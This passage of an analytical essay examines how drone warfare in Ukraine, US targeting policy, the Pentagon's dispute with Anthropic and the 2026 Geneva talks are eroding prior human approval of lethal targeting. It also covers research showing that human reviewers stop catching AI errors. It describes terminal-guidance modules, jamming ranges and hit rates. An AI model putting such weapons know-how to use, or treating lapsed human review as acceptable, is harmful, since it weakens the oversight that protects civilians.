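Small first-person-view (FPV) drones carry out many of the attacks. The pilot watches live video from the drone and steers it into the target, where it explodes. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 report from the Washington think tank CSIS, draws on dozens of interviews with manufacturers and Ukrainian officers. It describes several ways the radio link between pilot and drone can fail. Russian units place portable jammers beside valuable equipment, and each blocks signals within about 200 to 300 metres. Larger jammers cover wider areas, Ukraine's own jammers interfere with its drones, and hills or buildings can also block the signal.

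A drone flying at 100 km/h covers 250 metres in nine seconds. If the link fails at that distance from the target, the pilot can't correct for a gust of wind or a truck that drives off. Even a working link can lag by two or three seconds, in which the drone travels 55 to 85 metres.

Jamming therefore stops the pilot from controlling the drone or calling it back, whether or not it has guidance software. The software lets the drone continue to its target when it would otherwise probably miss, still armed and uncontrolled.

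Jamming made autonomy attractive, but there are other solutions that keep the pilot in control. Relay drones can pass the signal round obstacles, though they aren't always available. Both armies also fly drones controlled through a trailing optical fibre, which can't be jammed but limits their range.

### Holding a target that the pilot has chosen

VGI-9 provides final-stage guidance and is, according to manufacturers, one of the most widely used targeting systems in Ukraine. The pilot flies the drone towards the target area with the signal strength shown on screen. If jamming starts on the way, the pilot can switch on a cruise mode that holds the drone's height, speed and direction until it leaves the jammed zone. Once the pilot sees the target and locks on to it, the software steers the drone to it. The pilot can still make small adjustments to the aim while the radio link lasts.

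The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law sells a similar module, which consists of a camera and a small computer and costs about $50 to $100. The pilot flips a switch, a red square appears around the vehicle, and one algorithm follows the vehicle while another flies the drone.

Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who analyses lessons for a Ukrainian drone regiment, told Business Insider that many of the country's drones can now lock on to a target, the Bulgarian news site Dnes.bg reports. McAuliffe's *Lethal algorithms* reports that in November 2025 a Ukrainian drone lost its link and still hit the Russian tank that a person had chosen.

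Locking on still removes some oversight, because the pilot has to commit to a target while the link works. CSIS reports that better recognition software has raised the distance at which a drone can identify a target from 300 metres to an average of one kilometre in combat. At 100 km/h, a drone that locks on at the longer distance flies for 36 seconds after the pilot's choice instead of 11. In that time a civilian car could pull up beside the truck, or the soldiers could surrender, and the pilot can respond only if the link still works.

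### From stabilised flight to choosing a target

The functions below run from the least to the most consequential for human judgement. Engineers worked on several of them at once.

| Function | Documented in service | Tested | Planned or claimed by makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stabilised flight | Commercial camera drones, and cruise mode on some FPV drones | None reported separately | Automatic take-off and landing for small attack drones |
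| Navigation without satellite signals | Long-range drones that compare the ground with stored maps | One maker's small drone, over three miles | Whole missions in radio silence |
| Tracking a target that a person has selected | VGI-9, The Fourth Law's module and others | Dropping a bomb automatically instead of crashing, in a laboratory | Longer range on fixed-wing drones |
| Suggesting targets | Software that recognises vehicles, weapons and people | Cheaper versions for small drones | Better resistance to decoys |
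| Choosing and attacking without a person's choice | One Russian model, judging by Ukrainian analysis of wreckage | Russian drones in Zaporizhzhia and Ukrainian ones in Crimea | A Ukrainian attack in 2024, and products advertised as fully autonomous |

Drones gained these functions in different orders, depending on their job. On small FPV drones, software flew the last few hundred metres and pilots flew the rest. The Lyutyi, which Ukraine uses against Russian oil refineries, could fly parts of its route alone, but in early 2025 an operator still handled most of the final approach.

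In Ukraine's Spiderweb operation of June 2025, drones hidden in trucks attacked Russian air bases. Ukraine said that some drones lost their signal, followed their planned routes using AI, and set off their warheads automatically when they detected their targets. Planners had chosen the bases and aircraft to attack, but no pilot could confirm what those drones had detected before they exploded.

### When the last human decision becomes the launch

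A pilot who locks a drone on to a particular truck makes the last decision about the strike, because the pilot has picked what the drone will hit. If a commander picks only an area and the kinds of object to attack there, such as any truck at a crossroads, the last human decision is to launch, and the drone may hit a truck that no person has ever looked at.

A weapon that flies without a radio link can still have a target that a person has examined, like a cruise missile aimed at a building. Spiderweb is harder to classify, because planners had identified the aircraft at each base but had not necessarily assigned one to each drone.

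People can still limit where the drone operates and which types of object it attacks, but these limits don't cover how a particular object is being used. According to CSIS, one Ukrainian targeting kit recognises civilian cars and minivans as well as infantry and tanks. A rule that permits attacks on minivans doesn't distinguish one carrying soldiers from one carrying a family.

On the levels of automation scale, a drone that attacks only targets its pilot has approved is close to level 5. A drone that chooses its own targets and has no radio link is at level 10, because it can't receive a veto or report what it has done. Patriot's automatic mode, at level 6, still gave the crew a chance to intervene.

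### Hit rates and the argument for fewer misses

The usual figures come from CSIS's interviewees in the Ukrainian armed forces and industry, who said that 10% to 20% of drones hit their targets without software for final guidance and 70% to 80% with it. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, founder of the manufacturer The Fourth Law, told the Kyiv Independent that the hit rate rose from 20% to 80%, but this was a preliminary result from one brigade. Neither source compares pilots of equal skill against similar targets. Highly skilled pilots already hit 30% to 50% of the time by hand, so they would gain less from the software than beginners.

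Even so, the likely effect is large. Achieving 100 hits takes about 667 drones at a 15% hit rate but about 133 at 75%, which reduces the number that miss from about 567 to 33. Some of the drones that miss would land on houses or on people nobody meant to attack, so the guidance could save civilian lives as well as drones.

This argument works well when a person has chosen the target, but it doesn't apply when software chooses, because the hit rate measures whether a drone reached its target, not whether the target was legitimate. If the software chose a school bus and the drone hit it, the strike would count as a success. CSIS also notes that a "hit" usually means landing within a reasonable radius, which may be accurate enough for a tank in a field but much less acceptable for one parked beside a house.

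### Attacks in which nobody chose the final target

The earliest claim concerns a Ukrainian attack near Chasiv Yar, west of Bakhmut, around mid-2024. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, told New Scientist in 2026 that ten quadcopters had cut their links, searched for targets and attacked in what he called "Terminator mode". Nobody could see their video. People later flew other drones over the area and found that the attack had hit "a couple of soldiers" and a truck, according to UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*.

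Kokhanovskyy's company makes drones, so he has an interest in the story. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that Kyiv has not confirmed it. McAuliffe also questions whether drones programmed in advance really selected their own targets.

The evidence is better for the V2U, a drone Russia began using in early 2025, because it comes from wreckage. McAuliffe writes that Ukrainian analysts found an Nvidia computer running software that could choose targets, and that versions from late 2025 had no equipment for outside communication. Ukrainian air defence has also intercepted a Russian drone called the MS001, which carries a similar Nvidia computer, according to IBTimes Australia's *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*.

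The most fully described case is an attack on a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, which killed a 19-year-old student and two men. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises The New York Times' investigation. Ukrainian experts believe an operator programmed the drone, a cheap model called the Molniya, to fly to the petrol station, and that it then selected a target there itself, perhaps propane tanks. It was one of about six drones, and none was transmitting a radio signal. Recovered Molniyas had cameras and Nvidia computers but no antennas for contacting a pilot. The computer in the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia was not encrypted, so the experts could examine its stored images of the terrain and its code. They said the code showed which objects the drone had been trained to attack.

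This is strong evidence that the drone flew without a pilot. The evidence that it chose its own final target is weaker because it rests on Ukrainian officials' and experts' reading of the code. The officials showed reporters the wreckage of two other drones, but the article had no picture of the one that killed the three people. Even if their account is right, people disagree about how to describe the targeting. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) calls the targeting system autonomous, while McAuliffe calls the autonomy partial because operators picked the general area.

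That area was a city petrol station, where civilians were likely to be. A pilot who saw them might have turned away, but an operator who intended to attack a petrol station had already accepted much of the danger to them. As in Gaza, the orders may explain at least as much of the harm as the software.

Ukraine is testing similar weapons. Mykhailo Fedorov, its defence minister until July 2026, said that Ukrainian forces were testing drones in Russian-occupied Crimea that select targets independently. Meduza had found no reports of deaths from those tests by late August, and the drones were not in mass production.

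### What Ukraine's rules require

UNITED24 Media, a state-backed outlet, reports that Ukraine's defence ministry prohibits fully autonomous operation and requires a person to verify the target in the final stages. In the same article, it reports that Ukraine has no official policy on deploying autonomous weapons. Small Wars Journal describes a ban on AI in the final stage of interception. Read literally, that ban would outlaw the guidance that Ukrainian drones already use. CSIS found in 2025 that Ukrainian law did not define an autonomous weapon. The rule most plausibly requires pilots to choose targets in normal operations and leaves room for tests, but its limits would then depend heavily on what the ministry counts as a test.

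Danylo Tsvok heads the defence ministry's AI centre, which opened in March 2026. In April he told AP (2026) that the goal was efficiency on the battlefield, not "reaching 100% autonomy". In June he told Reuters that Ukraine keeps a human in the loop for combat decisions, but that AI systems could eventually become too fast for people, whose presence would then slow decisions down (Military Times, *Ukraine’s defense AI chief predicts ‘new paradigm’ of warfare*, 2026). His centre still describes its approach as "human in the loop", according to LB.ua's *Питання не в тому як досягти 100 автономності* (2026).

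In an interview published on 31 July, Fedorov called autonomous systems that attack targets the next stage of the war and said battles between AI-controlled drones would follow, according to NV's *БПЛА наносят оккупантам 95% потерь на фронте*. On 26 September he announced Army of Robots, a private programme to replace soldiers at the front. Its publicity still describes people controlling the machines from a safe distance, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Ex-defense minister Fedorov announces new 'Army of Robots' initiative* (2026).

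Andrew Hoskins, who studies AI and war at the University of Edinburgh, objects to the rule for a different reason. He told UNITED24 Media that the human in the loop is an illusion because operators face constant pressure to defer to the AI's speed and authority. This objection seems stronger for targets the AI suggests than for those a pilot finds alone. It also supports giving operators more time and information, not necessarily removing them.

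There are also practical reasons to keep operators. One expert interviewed for UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* says a drone could develop an error on a 200-kilometre flight and endanger friendly troops or civilians. He expects operators to remain in the short and medium term, even if they only guide a drone to the right area before it searches for the target. But under the definition above, that arrangement already moves the last human decision to before the strike.

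### A gradual approach and a sudden crossing

CSIS describes Ukraine's method as "step-by-step", and each step had a good reason. Stored maps help a drone navigate when it has lost satellite signals, target lock keeps it on target if it is jammed in the last few seconds of flight, and recognition software helps a tired pilot find a camouflaged gun. Together, these features left the pilot with fewer tasks and less time in contact with the drone. They also made the final change easy, because a drone that can find its way, recognise a truck and follow it already has most of what it needs to choose the truck as a target on its own.

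The human role in choosing targets did not shrink in the same way. A person chose every target through all the earlier steps, but chooses none on a drone that selects its own. If Kokhanovskyy's account is accurate, his ten drones began selecting their own targets when someone switched their mode after launch. *Fully Autonomous Killer Drones, update*, by the newsletter writer craigssmith, likewise treats the claimed attack as removing the last human step from weapons that could already do the rest.

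The Fourth Law told CSIS about a five-step plan for full autonomy. The plan listed new capabilities but set no error rate for the drones to meet before the pilot gave up the choice, so it was a product plan rather than a staged reduction in human oversight. According to CSIS, the armed forces' long-term aim still left engagement decisions to people. The Crimea tests went beyond that aim, which gives some support to the claim that small steps can add up to more than anyone first agreed to.

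Pilots still flew most drones in June 2026. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million it built that year. LB.ua reported in October that use of AI-equipped drones was growing. If armies adopt self-targeting models a few thousand at a time, the total will rise smoothly, as the number of Claude Code users with automatic approval did when they switched one by one.

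That growth could be hard to see from outside. According to Small Wars Journal, a software update can greatly extend what an existing weapon does, while military rules assume that equipment stays much the same after the army buys it. An inspector might notice a drone with no antenna, like those in Zaporizhzhia. But if a drone still has one, the same camera and computer could track a target the pilot chose on one flight and select a target without the pilot on the next.

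## United States targeting policy from 2012 to 2026, and the treaty talks

The US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, does not prohibit fully autonomous weapons. Ukraine's defence ministry reportedly prohibits fully autonomous operation, even though its forces have tested drones that select their own targets. The US department's main rule, Directive 3000.09, allows weapons that select and attack targets by themselves, but senior officials must approve most of them first. The department issued the directive in November 2012 and revised it in January 2023.

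### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The current policy, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires every weapon's design to leave the people who command and operate it "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force. It doesn't define "appropriate", and Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the department for keeping this ambiguity when it revised the rule.

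Some other requirements are more specific. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask the operator for further input. The controls must show what the weapon is doing and how to switch its functions on and off. The department must test the weapon under realistic conditions, against an enemy trying to defeat it, and train the people who will use it.

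None of this requires a person to approve each shot. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets "without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. Such a group could be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not all tanks of a certain model. A Ukrainian drone that follows a truck its pilot has chosen would be semi-autonomous, while one sent to attack any truck at a crossroads would be autonomous.

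Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the forces can use it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the department's head of research in the first review and its head of acquisition in the second. In the first review, they check the design, the test plans and the risks to people and objects that are not targets. In the second, they check test results, training and whether someone will monitor the weapon for changes that could make it fail. Lawyers review the weapon at both stages.

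Many systems don't need this review:

| Example | Category under the directive | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Software that suggests targets to analysts | Outside the directive, or semi-autonomous if part of a weapon | No |
| Drone that follows a truck its pilot has chosen | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Missile defence of a base that fires unless the crew stops it, like Patriot's automatic mode | Autonomous, supervised by an operator | No |
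| Jammer that chooses which enemy radars to disrupt | Autonomous, but non-lethal | No |
| Drone sent to attack any truck in an area | Autonomous | Yes, twice |

The first row matters most for software like Israel's Lavender. A program that ranks thousands of people as possible targets needs no senior review if an operator makes the selection, and the directive sets no minimum time for the operator to spend on each person.

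For weapons that do need it, the review works like a preset limit. If forces use an approved drone for 1,000 attacks, officials have examined the design twice and nobody has to approve each attack. A substantial change in the algorithm, mission or type of target requires a new review, which partly answers the concern that a software update could turn a guided drone into one that picks its own targets. But someone first has to decide that the change is substantial. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review for urgent military need.

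The 2023 directive differs only slightly from the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012). The 2012 version required semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned craft to be designed so that they would not pick new targets if they lost contact with their operators. The 2023 version drops that sentence, but the effect may be slight because a drone designed to pick new targets would count as autonomous and need senior review anyway. The 2012 version also did not allow an urgent waiver to remove the legal review. The 2023 waiver clause omits that exception, although another part of the directive still requires legal reviews. Neither version forbids weapons that select people as targets, but such weapons don't qualify for the exemption for defensive systems.

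A Pentagon official called the revision "a clarification, not a major change", according to ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023). Breaking Defense reported that the revision added a flowchart and a working group but no major new limits. The directive binds only the Defense Department. *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*, from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, points out that it does not cover the CIA, which has flown armed drones abroad.

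### Maven and the time spent on each target

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because drones were recording more video than analysts could watch. Software searched the video for vehicles, buildings and people. Google, an early contractor, left the project after its employees protested in 2018. The later Maven Smart System, built largely by the data company Palantir, combines images and other intelligence on one map and marks possible targets. After a person accepts a target, the system can help match it to an available weapon and send the details to the unit that will fire. Staff used to do much of this by moving information between separate systems by hand. A person still makes the decision, but can handle many more targets.

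The best-known figures come from the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which tested Maven in exercises. In 2024 Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reported that about 20 people using the system could match the output of the more than 2,000 targeting staff who worked on the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Bloomberg reported the same year that one operator could sign off on 80 targets an hour with Maven and 30 without it.

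That cuts the time per target from two minutes to 45 seconds. If the software only saved the operator from copying coordinates, the review could be as careful as before. But the operator needed to be careful because Maven made many mistakes. Bloomberg also reported that soldiers in the corps correctly identified tanks about 84% of the time and Maven about 60%, with worse results in snow. If six in ten of its labels were right, 80 proposed targets would include 32 mistakes. The software has probably improved since then, so these figures are better evidence of the early trade-off between speed and accuracy than of Maven's current error rate.

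The corps also set itself a goal of 1,000 decisions an hour on whether to accept or dismiss targets. If 20 people shared the work equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision, while a single commander who had to approve every decision would have 3.6 seconds for each.

US forces used Maven in combat in February 2024, when it helped find targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria. Officials said people checked what the software proposed. Less is known about how the military used AI in the 2026 war with Iran. Bloomberg reported, in a story carried by NDTV, that the AI company Anthropic provided tools on the Pentagon's classified networks, including for operations in Iran. The report shows that the military used AI in the war, but not how many targets Maven proposed or how long anyone spent checking them.

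During the war, a strike in the city of Minab hit a primary school next to a naval base belonging to Iran's Revolutionary Guards and killed an estimated 120 children. The Pentagon announced an investigation. Bloomberg's account does not attribute the strike to AI, and the use of AI elsewhere in the war is not evidence that AI selected the school. If the strike was a mistake, an outdated map, a person's judgement or a weapon that missed could equally have caused it.

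### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new version of its joint targeting doctrine, the official procedures US forces use to decide what to attack. It did not publish the document, and the latest public version dates from 2018. Bloomberg obtained the new text and described it in June.

A new chapter on the future of targeting describes current practice as "human in the loop", meaning that a person initiates each action. It envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". This would replace prior approval with supervision with veto, as happened when Patriot crews switched to automatic mode. The chapter also suggests that the speed of future warfare and opponents' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

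These passages describe a possible future, so they don't themselves authorise a weapon or end anyone's duty to approve a strike. Under the doctrine, staff must avoid relying too much on AI without human oversight, and commanders remain responsible for attacks in their area whatever tools they use. The doctrine also states that AI-enhanced decisions raise "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and need unambiguous ethical guidelines, but it does not supply them.

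Some targeting experts told Bloomberg that more automation could help prevent mistakes. A program could compare each proposed target with public sources such as Google Maps and alert a person to anything odd. If analysts had listed a building as a barracks and the public map showed a school, the program could flag the conflict every time, even at the end of a long shift. This would add a preset check on human decisions without requiring anyone to give up prior approval. It would work only if the map was right and a person took the alert seriously, which Citigroup's traders often did not.

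The decision not to publish matters because doctrine is one of the few dated records that would show a move away from prior approval. A Joint Staff spokesperson called the revisions "significant" and said they followed a process of several years. If so, officials planned the change openly among themselves, but legislators and the public could not easily compare the new text with the old.

### The June memorandum and the dispute with Anthropic

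On 5 June President Trump ordered the military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required a review every year after that. The new version must ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command and operational authorities".

A weapon can meet that standard without anyone approving its targets. If a general with the right authority orders 50 drones to attack vehicles in a valley, the attack respects the chain of command even if the drones select every vehicle. Whether a person must approve targets beforehand depends on what the updated directive adds. The update was due by 3 September, and the Pentagon does not appear to have announced one, though it could have issued it quietly, as it did with the targeting doctrine.

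According to Small Wars Journal's summary, agencies must also make sure that their AI is reliable and controllable, and their contracts must stop suppliers from disabling important systems without the government's consent. They must also end contracts with companies that show a "repeated pattern of conduct" contrary to the policy, with exceptions lasting no more than a year. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), this means ending contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products.

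Anthropic wanted its Pentagon contract to guarantee that the military would not use its technology in fully autonomous weapons or for surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the technology was not yet reliable enough for such weapons and that people should make the final decision to use force. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth replied that the company must allow any use the Pentagon considered lawful.

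Trump then tried to bar every federal agency from using Claude, and Hegseth moved to classify Anthropic as a supply chain risk, according to an Associated Press report in Broadband Breakfast, *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). That label is intended for suppliers that a foreign adversary might use to sabotage national security systems. Anthropic sued in response to these actions, so a victory would not necessarily make human approval a requirement for any weapon.

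The Pentagon has a serious argument, whether or not the label is justified. Elected officials, unlike suppliers, answer to voters for how the military uses force. Commanders also can't rely on software that its maker might switch off over a policy disagreement. But Anthropic's condition would have been stricter than the government's own rule, Directive 3000.09, which permits autonomous weapons after review. The memorandum requires agencies to drop suppliers that insist on such conditions, and so removes a source of limits that did not depend on the Pentagon's own judgement.

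### The Senate committee's rules

Congress may set its own limits. On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the annual defence policy bill that would write parts of Directive 3000.09 into law, including the senior review. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would also require autonomous weapons to let people supervise them and intervene in or end an attack. The weapons would need a fail-safe that returns them to manual control, and would have to record the data and logic behind each choice of target. The Pentagon would collect reports of failures and near misses in one place.

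The rules on supervision and intervention would require that a person be able to stop an attack, but not that a person approve it first. They could still be stricter than the directive in one important respect, because a drone that searches for its own targets without a radio link can't receive an order to stop and so, read literally, the rules would prohibit it. The Pentagon would probably argue that a time limit or a geographic boundary is also a way to end an attack.

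The record-keeping rule would help people review decisions afterwards, and similar records could settle part of the argument over Lavender. The stored data and logic would show why a system had selected a target, but not how carefully a person had checked it, unless the system also recorded the time between proposal and approval.

The committee's draft largely endorses autonomous weapons and urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. The exception is nuclear weapons, where the draft would forbid autonomous systems or AI from making any decision to launch or detonate. When the committee finished, the draft still had to pass the full Senate and be reconciled with the House of Representatives' version.

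### The Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September, Hegseth announced plans for a new military command for drones and robots. *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'* (Peniston, 2026) describes it as the 12th combatant command, the highest level of US military headquarters. Owen West, who previously directed the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, is to lead Project Agincourt, the team preparing the command.

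Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the team intends to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and have an initial version of the command working by 1 October 2027. The command is meant to bring together scattered drone programmes and help industry build cheap unmanned systems quickly.

Reports differ on whether Congress must approve the new command. Vincent writes that a new command must be authorised by law. According to the National Law Review, the president can create it under existing powers and tell Congress within 60 days, although the Senate would have to confirm its commander, and its special budget and buying powers might need legislation. The Senate committee's draft includes a similar command.

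None of this changes who approves a target. Remotely piloted drones and drones that select their own targets are both unmanned, and the command could buy either. It would affect oversight through the number of drones it buys. If one pilot must choose each target, an army that wants 10,000 drones to attack at once needs 10,000 pilots. A command judged by how many cheap drones it delivers will have a reason to prefer designs that need fewer people, and choosing targets may be the easiest task left to automate.

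### "A human is always in the loop"

When Bloomberg asked about the targeting doctrine, a Pentagon official replied that the department "ensures that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". The official added that the department's AI does not "autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. On the day of Bloomberg's report, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, promised to give commanders a network of AI agents while "keeping human judgment at the center of every targeting decision".

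The statement describes the department's current practice and the doctrine concerns the future, so they don't contradict each other. Directive 3000.09 does not require a human in the loop, so officials could end that practice for a weapon that had passed review without changing the directive. They would also have to decide which decisions are "critical". The statement would still be accurate if a person reviewed each target for only 3.6 seconds.

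Michael Santoro, a professor of management at Santa Clara University, argues that the Pentagon should not rely so heavily on the person in the loop. In an article for the Modern War Institute, part of the US Military Academy, he imagines troops who see a white van after receiving a report of a threat connected with one. The van may contain explosives or a family, and the troops can judge only by its movements, the time of day and its distance from a known threat.

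Santoro argues that if those clues are regular enough to guide a soldier, engineers can build them into a model. Otherwise the soldier is relying on intuition under stress, a poor basis for a decision to kill. Either way, someone must accept some risk of letting a dangerous van pass and some risk of attacking a harmless one. He thinks senior people should settle this balance in advance, consistently and with legal advice, instead of leaving it to whoever is watching. Operators would then monitor the system for signs that it was failing as a whole, such as an unusual pattern of attacks, and step in if they saw them.

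The Patriot shootings support part of this. Narrower criteria for identifying a missile, chosen months earlier, would probably have done more to save the British Tornado than a second look by the crew.

But the same case shows that a design flaw can persist after it is found, since tests before the war had already shown that Patriot misclassified objects. A design flaw can also affect more decisions than one person's mistake. If 100 soldiers each judge ten vans and one soldier has a badly mistaken idea of what a threat looks like, the error can affect only that soldier's ten vans. If software that judges all 1,000 vans has the same error, it can affect every van that fits the mistaken description until someone notices.

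Santoro's argument also covers fewer cases than its conclusion may suggest, because he rejects only the last-minute override by a person who is under extreme time pressure and knows no more than the system. The officers in Gaza often had more time and could have looked at the intelligence behind a score. One Patriot battery in Iraq held fire on a US jet while its officers examined the flight data. Prior approval by a reviewer who has time and another source of information can still catch what the designers missed.

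Control at the design stage would also need strong testing. Under the Senate committee's draft, the Pentagon's office for operational testing would have to make sure that autonomous weapons work as expected in realistic conditions. The Pentagon's budget request for the year would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association.

### The Geneva conference of November 2026

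Many governments want international law to specify how much control people must keep over autonomous weapons. Countries have discussed these weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states that restricts arms such as booby traps and blinding lasers. Members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal.

They had met the same obstacle at their previous review conference, in December 2021. Russia and the United States opposed binding limits, and the conference sent the matter back to a group of experts, according to Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter*. Members agreed only to recognise principles from 2019, under which people must remain responsible for the use of such weapons at all times. A commander can be responsible for a drone's attack without having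 approved its target, so those principles do not require prior approval either. The US delegation argued at the time that a non-binding text could still clarify what existing law requires and encourage responsible conduct.

Before the 2026 conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on rules to prohibit or restrict autonomous weapons. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for negotiations to begin.

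Russia objected to the agenda on the first day. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that Russia's procedural objections led to the cancellation of several formal meetings, and delegates carried on informally. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Two EU diplomats said Britain, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also resisted binding rules. France suggested a document with binding and non-binding parts. By the final hours, countries that wanted a treaty had softened their demands because they feared leaving with nothing.

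On 21 November, the delegates agreed to "elaborate" an instrument on autonomous weapons, and a group of government experts will report in 2028. The conference's president, Julien Thöni, told reporters that some delegations had refused to accept the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. He said the work would clarify which weapons international humanitarian law can prohibit and which it can only regulate. The text leaves open whether the instrument will be binding.

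WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called this a "significant achievement" but accepted that others would view it less favorably. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate". Supporters of a treaty could instead negotiate one among themselves, as many countries did when they banned anti-personnel landmines. That would avoid the veto, but the treaty would not bind the United States, Russia or Israel unless they joined.

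Even a binding treaty might not solve much of the problem. The Israeli officers who used Lavender described a person approving every name, so a rule that only required human approval would not have changed what they did. The rule would also need to cover the quality of the review, including how much time and independent information the reviewer has. Another country would find those conditions much harder to verify than whether a drone has an antenna. The experts are due to report in 2028, after the Pentagon's target date for having its Autonomous Warfare Command working.

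## Why reviewers stop checking while the rules still require it

A rule that requires human approval can stay in force for years while reviewers catch fewer and fewer mistakes. Citigroup's traders got used to clicking past warnings, Patriot crews relied on the computer's classification, and one officer in Gaza said he spent about 20 seconds on each name. Time pressure and orders explain part of this, but reviewers also become less careful when nobody tells them to hurry. Because the system is usually right, checking rarely finds a mistake, and reviewers become less attentive. They come to follow the system's output, and managers can then give them more cases because nothing seems to have gone wrong.

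### Why checking stops paying

Suppose a reviewer spends five minutes on each case and notices 80% of the errors. If the system is wrong in 2% of cases, she finds an error about every five hours. If the system's error rate falls to 0.1%, she finds one about every 104 hours, or two and a half working weeks. Skipping the check also seldom has visible consequences. At the lower error rate, someone who approves 100 cases unread has a 90% chance of letting through no errors.

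A Drexel University professor, cited by Inc. Russia (2026), describes a hidden risk of adopting AI. A system may work reliably for months, so staff learn that checking rarely changes the result. When the system fails, their employer still expects them to step in and take responsibility.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made the classic version of this argument in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which dealt mainly with industrial plants and aircraft. Designers see the operator as unreliable, so they automate whatever they can and leave the operator to watch for rare failures and take over when one occurs. But people are bad at watching for rare events. Bainbridge cited laboratory research in which even motivated people could not keep their attention on a display where little happened for more than about half an hour.

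She also pointed out that engineers install an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to judge whether it is doing the job well. If the computer weighs more factors than a person can, and faster, the operator can judge only whether the result looks plausible. Operators also lose practice at the task, which makes them less able to take over.

A test of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, suggests that reviewers can stop checking even when they have to approve each decision. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes 1,053 paid testers who approved or refused the agent's commands in a practice environment. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not what for. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced one of the ordinary requests. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it.

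Testers refused about 17% of the planted dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Each tester saw only one such command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who got through 50 requests may have been quicker to click. The testers also had no code of their own to lose. Still, the planted commands give a direct count of the errors testers missed.

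### Experiments with wrong advice

A reviewer who looks carefully can still be misled, because seeing the system's answer first makes it harder to reach a different one. Flight-simulator studies from the 1990s found this among professional pilots. *The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion article, reports that pilots made errors about 55% of the time in some scenarios, even though they had the information needed to catch the problem.

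In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and rate each on the standard scale of suspicion. The radiologists saw a suggested rating for each mammogram, supposedly from AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the software. The researchers made 12 of the next 40 suggestions wrong.

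| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but when the suggestion was wrong, even the most experienced group gave the correct rating less than half the time. A wrong rating doesn't always mean a missed cancer, since it can be one category off without changing what happens to the patient. Radiologists may also be less careful in an experiment than with real patients. In the Swedish screening trial, radiologists did not simply follow the software.

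In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn gave about 9,000 adults in nine countries a military task, identifying aircraft, and let them change their answers after advice from an AI system or a human analyst. People with the least experience of AI tended to distrust it slightly. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this overreliance levelled off among those who knew most. A short introduction to AI could therefore make a new reviewer worse at catching its mistakes. The participants were members of the public, so the result is only indirect evidence about soldiers.

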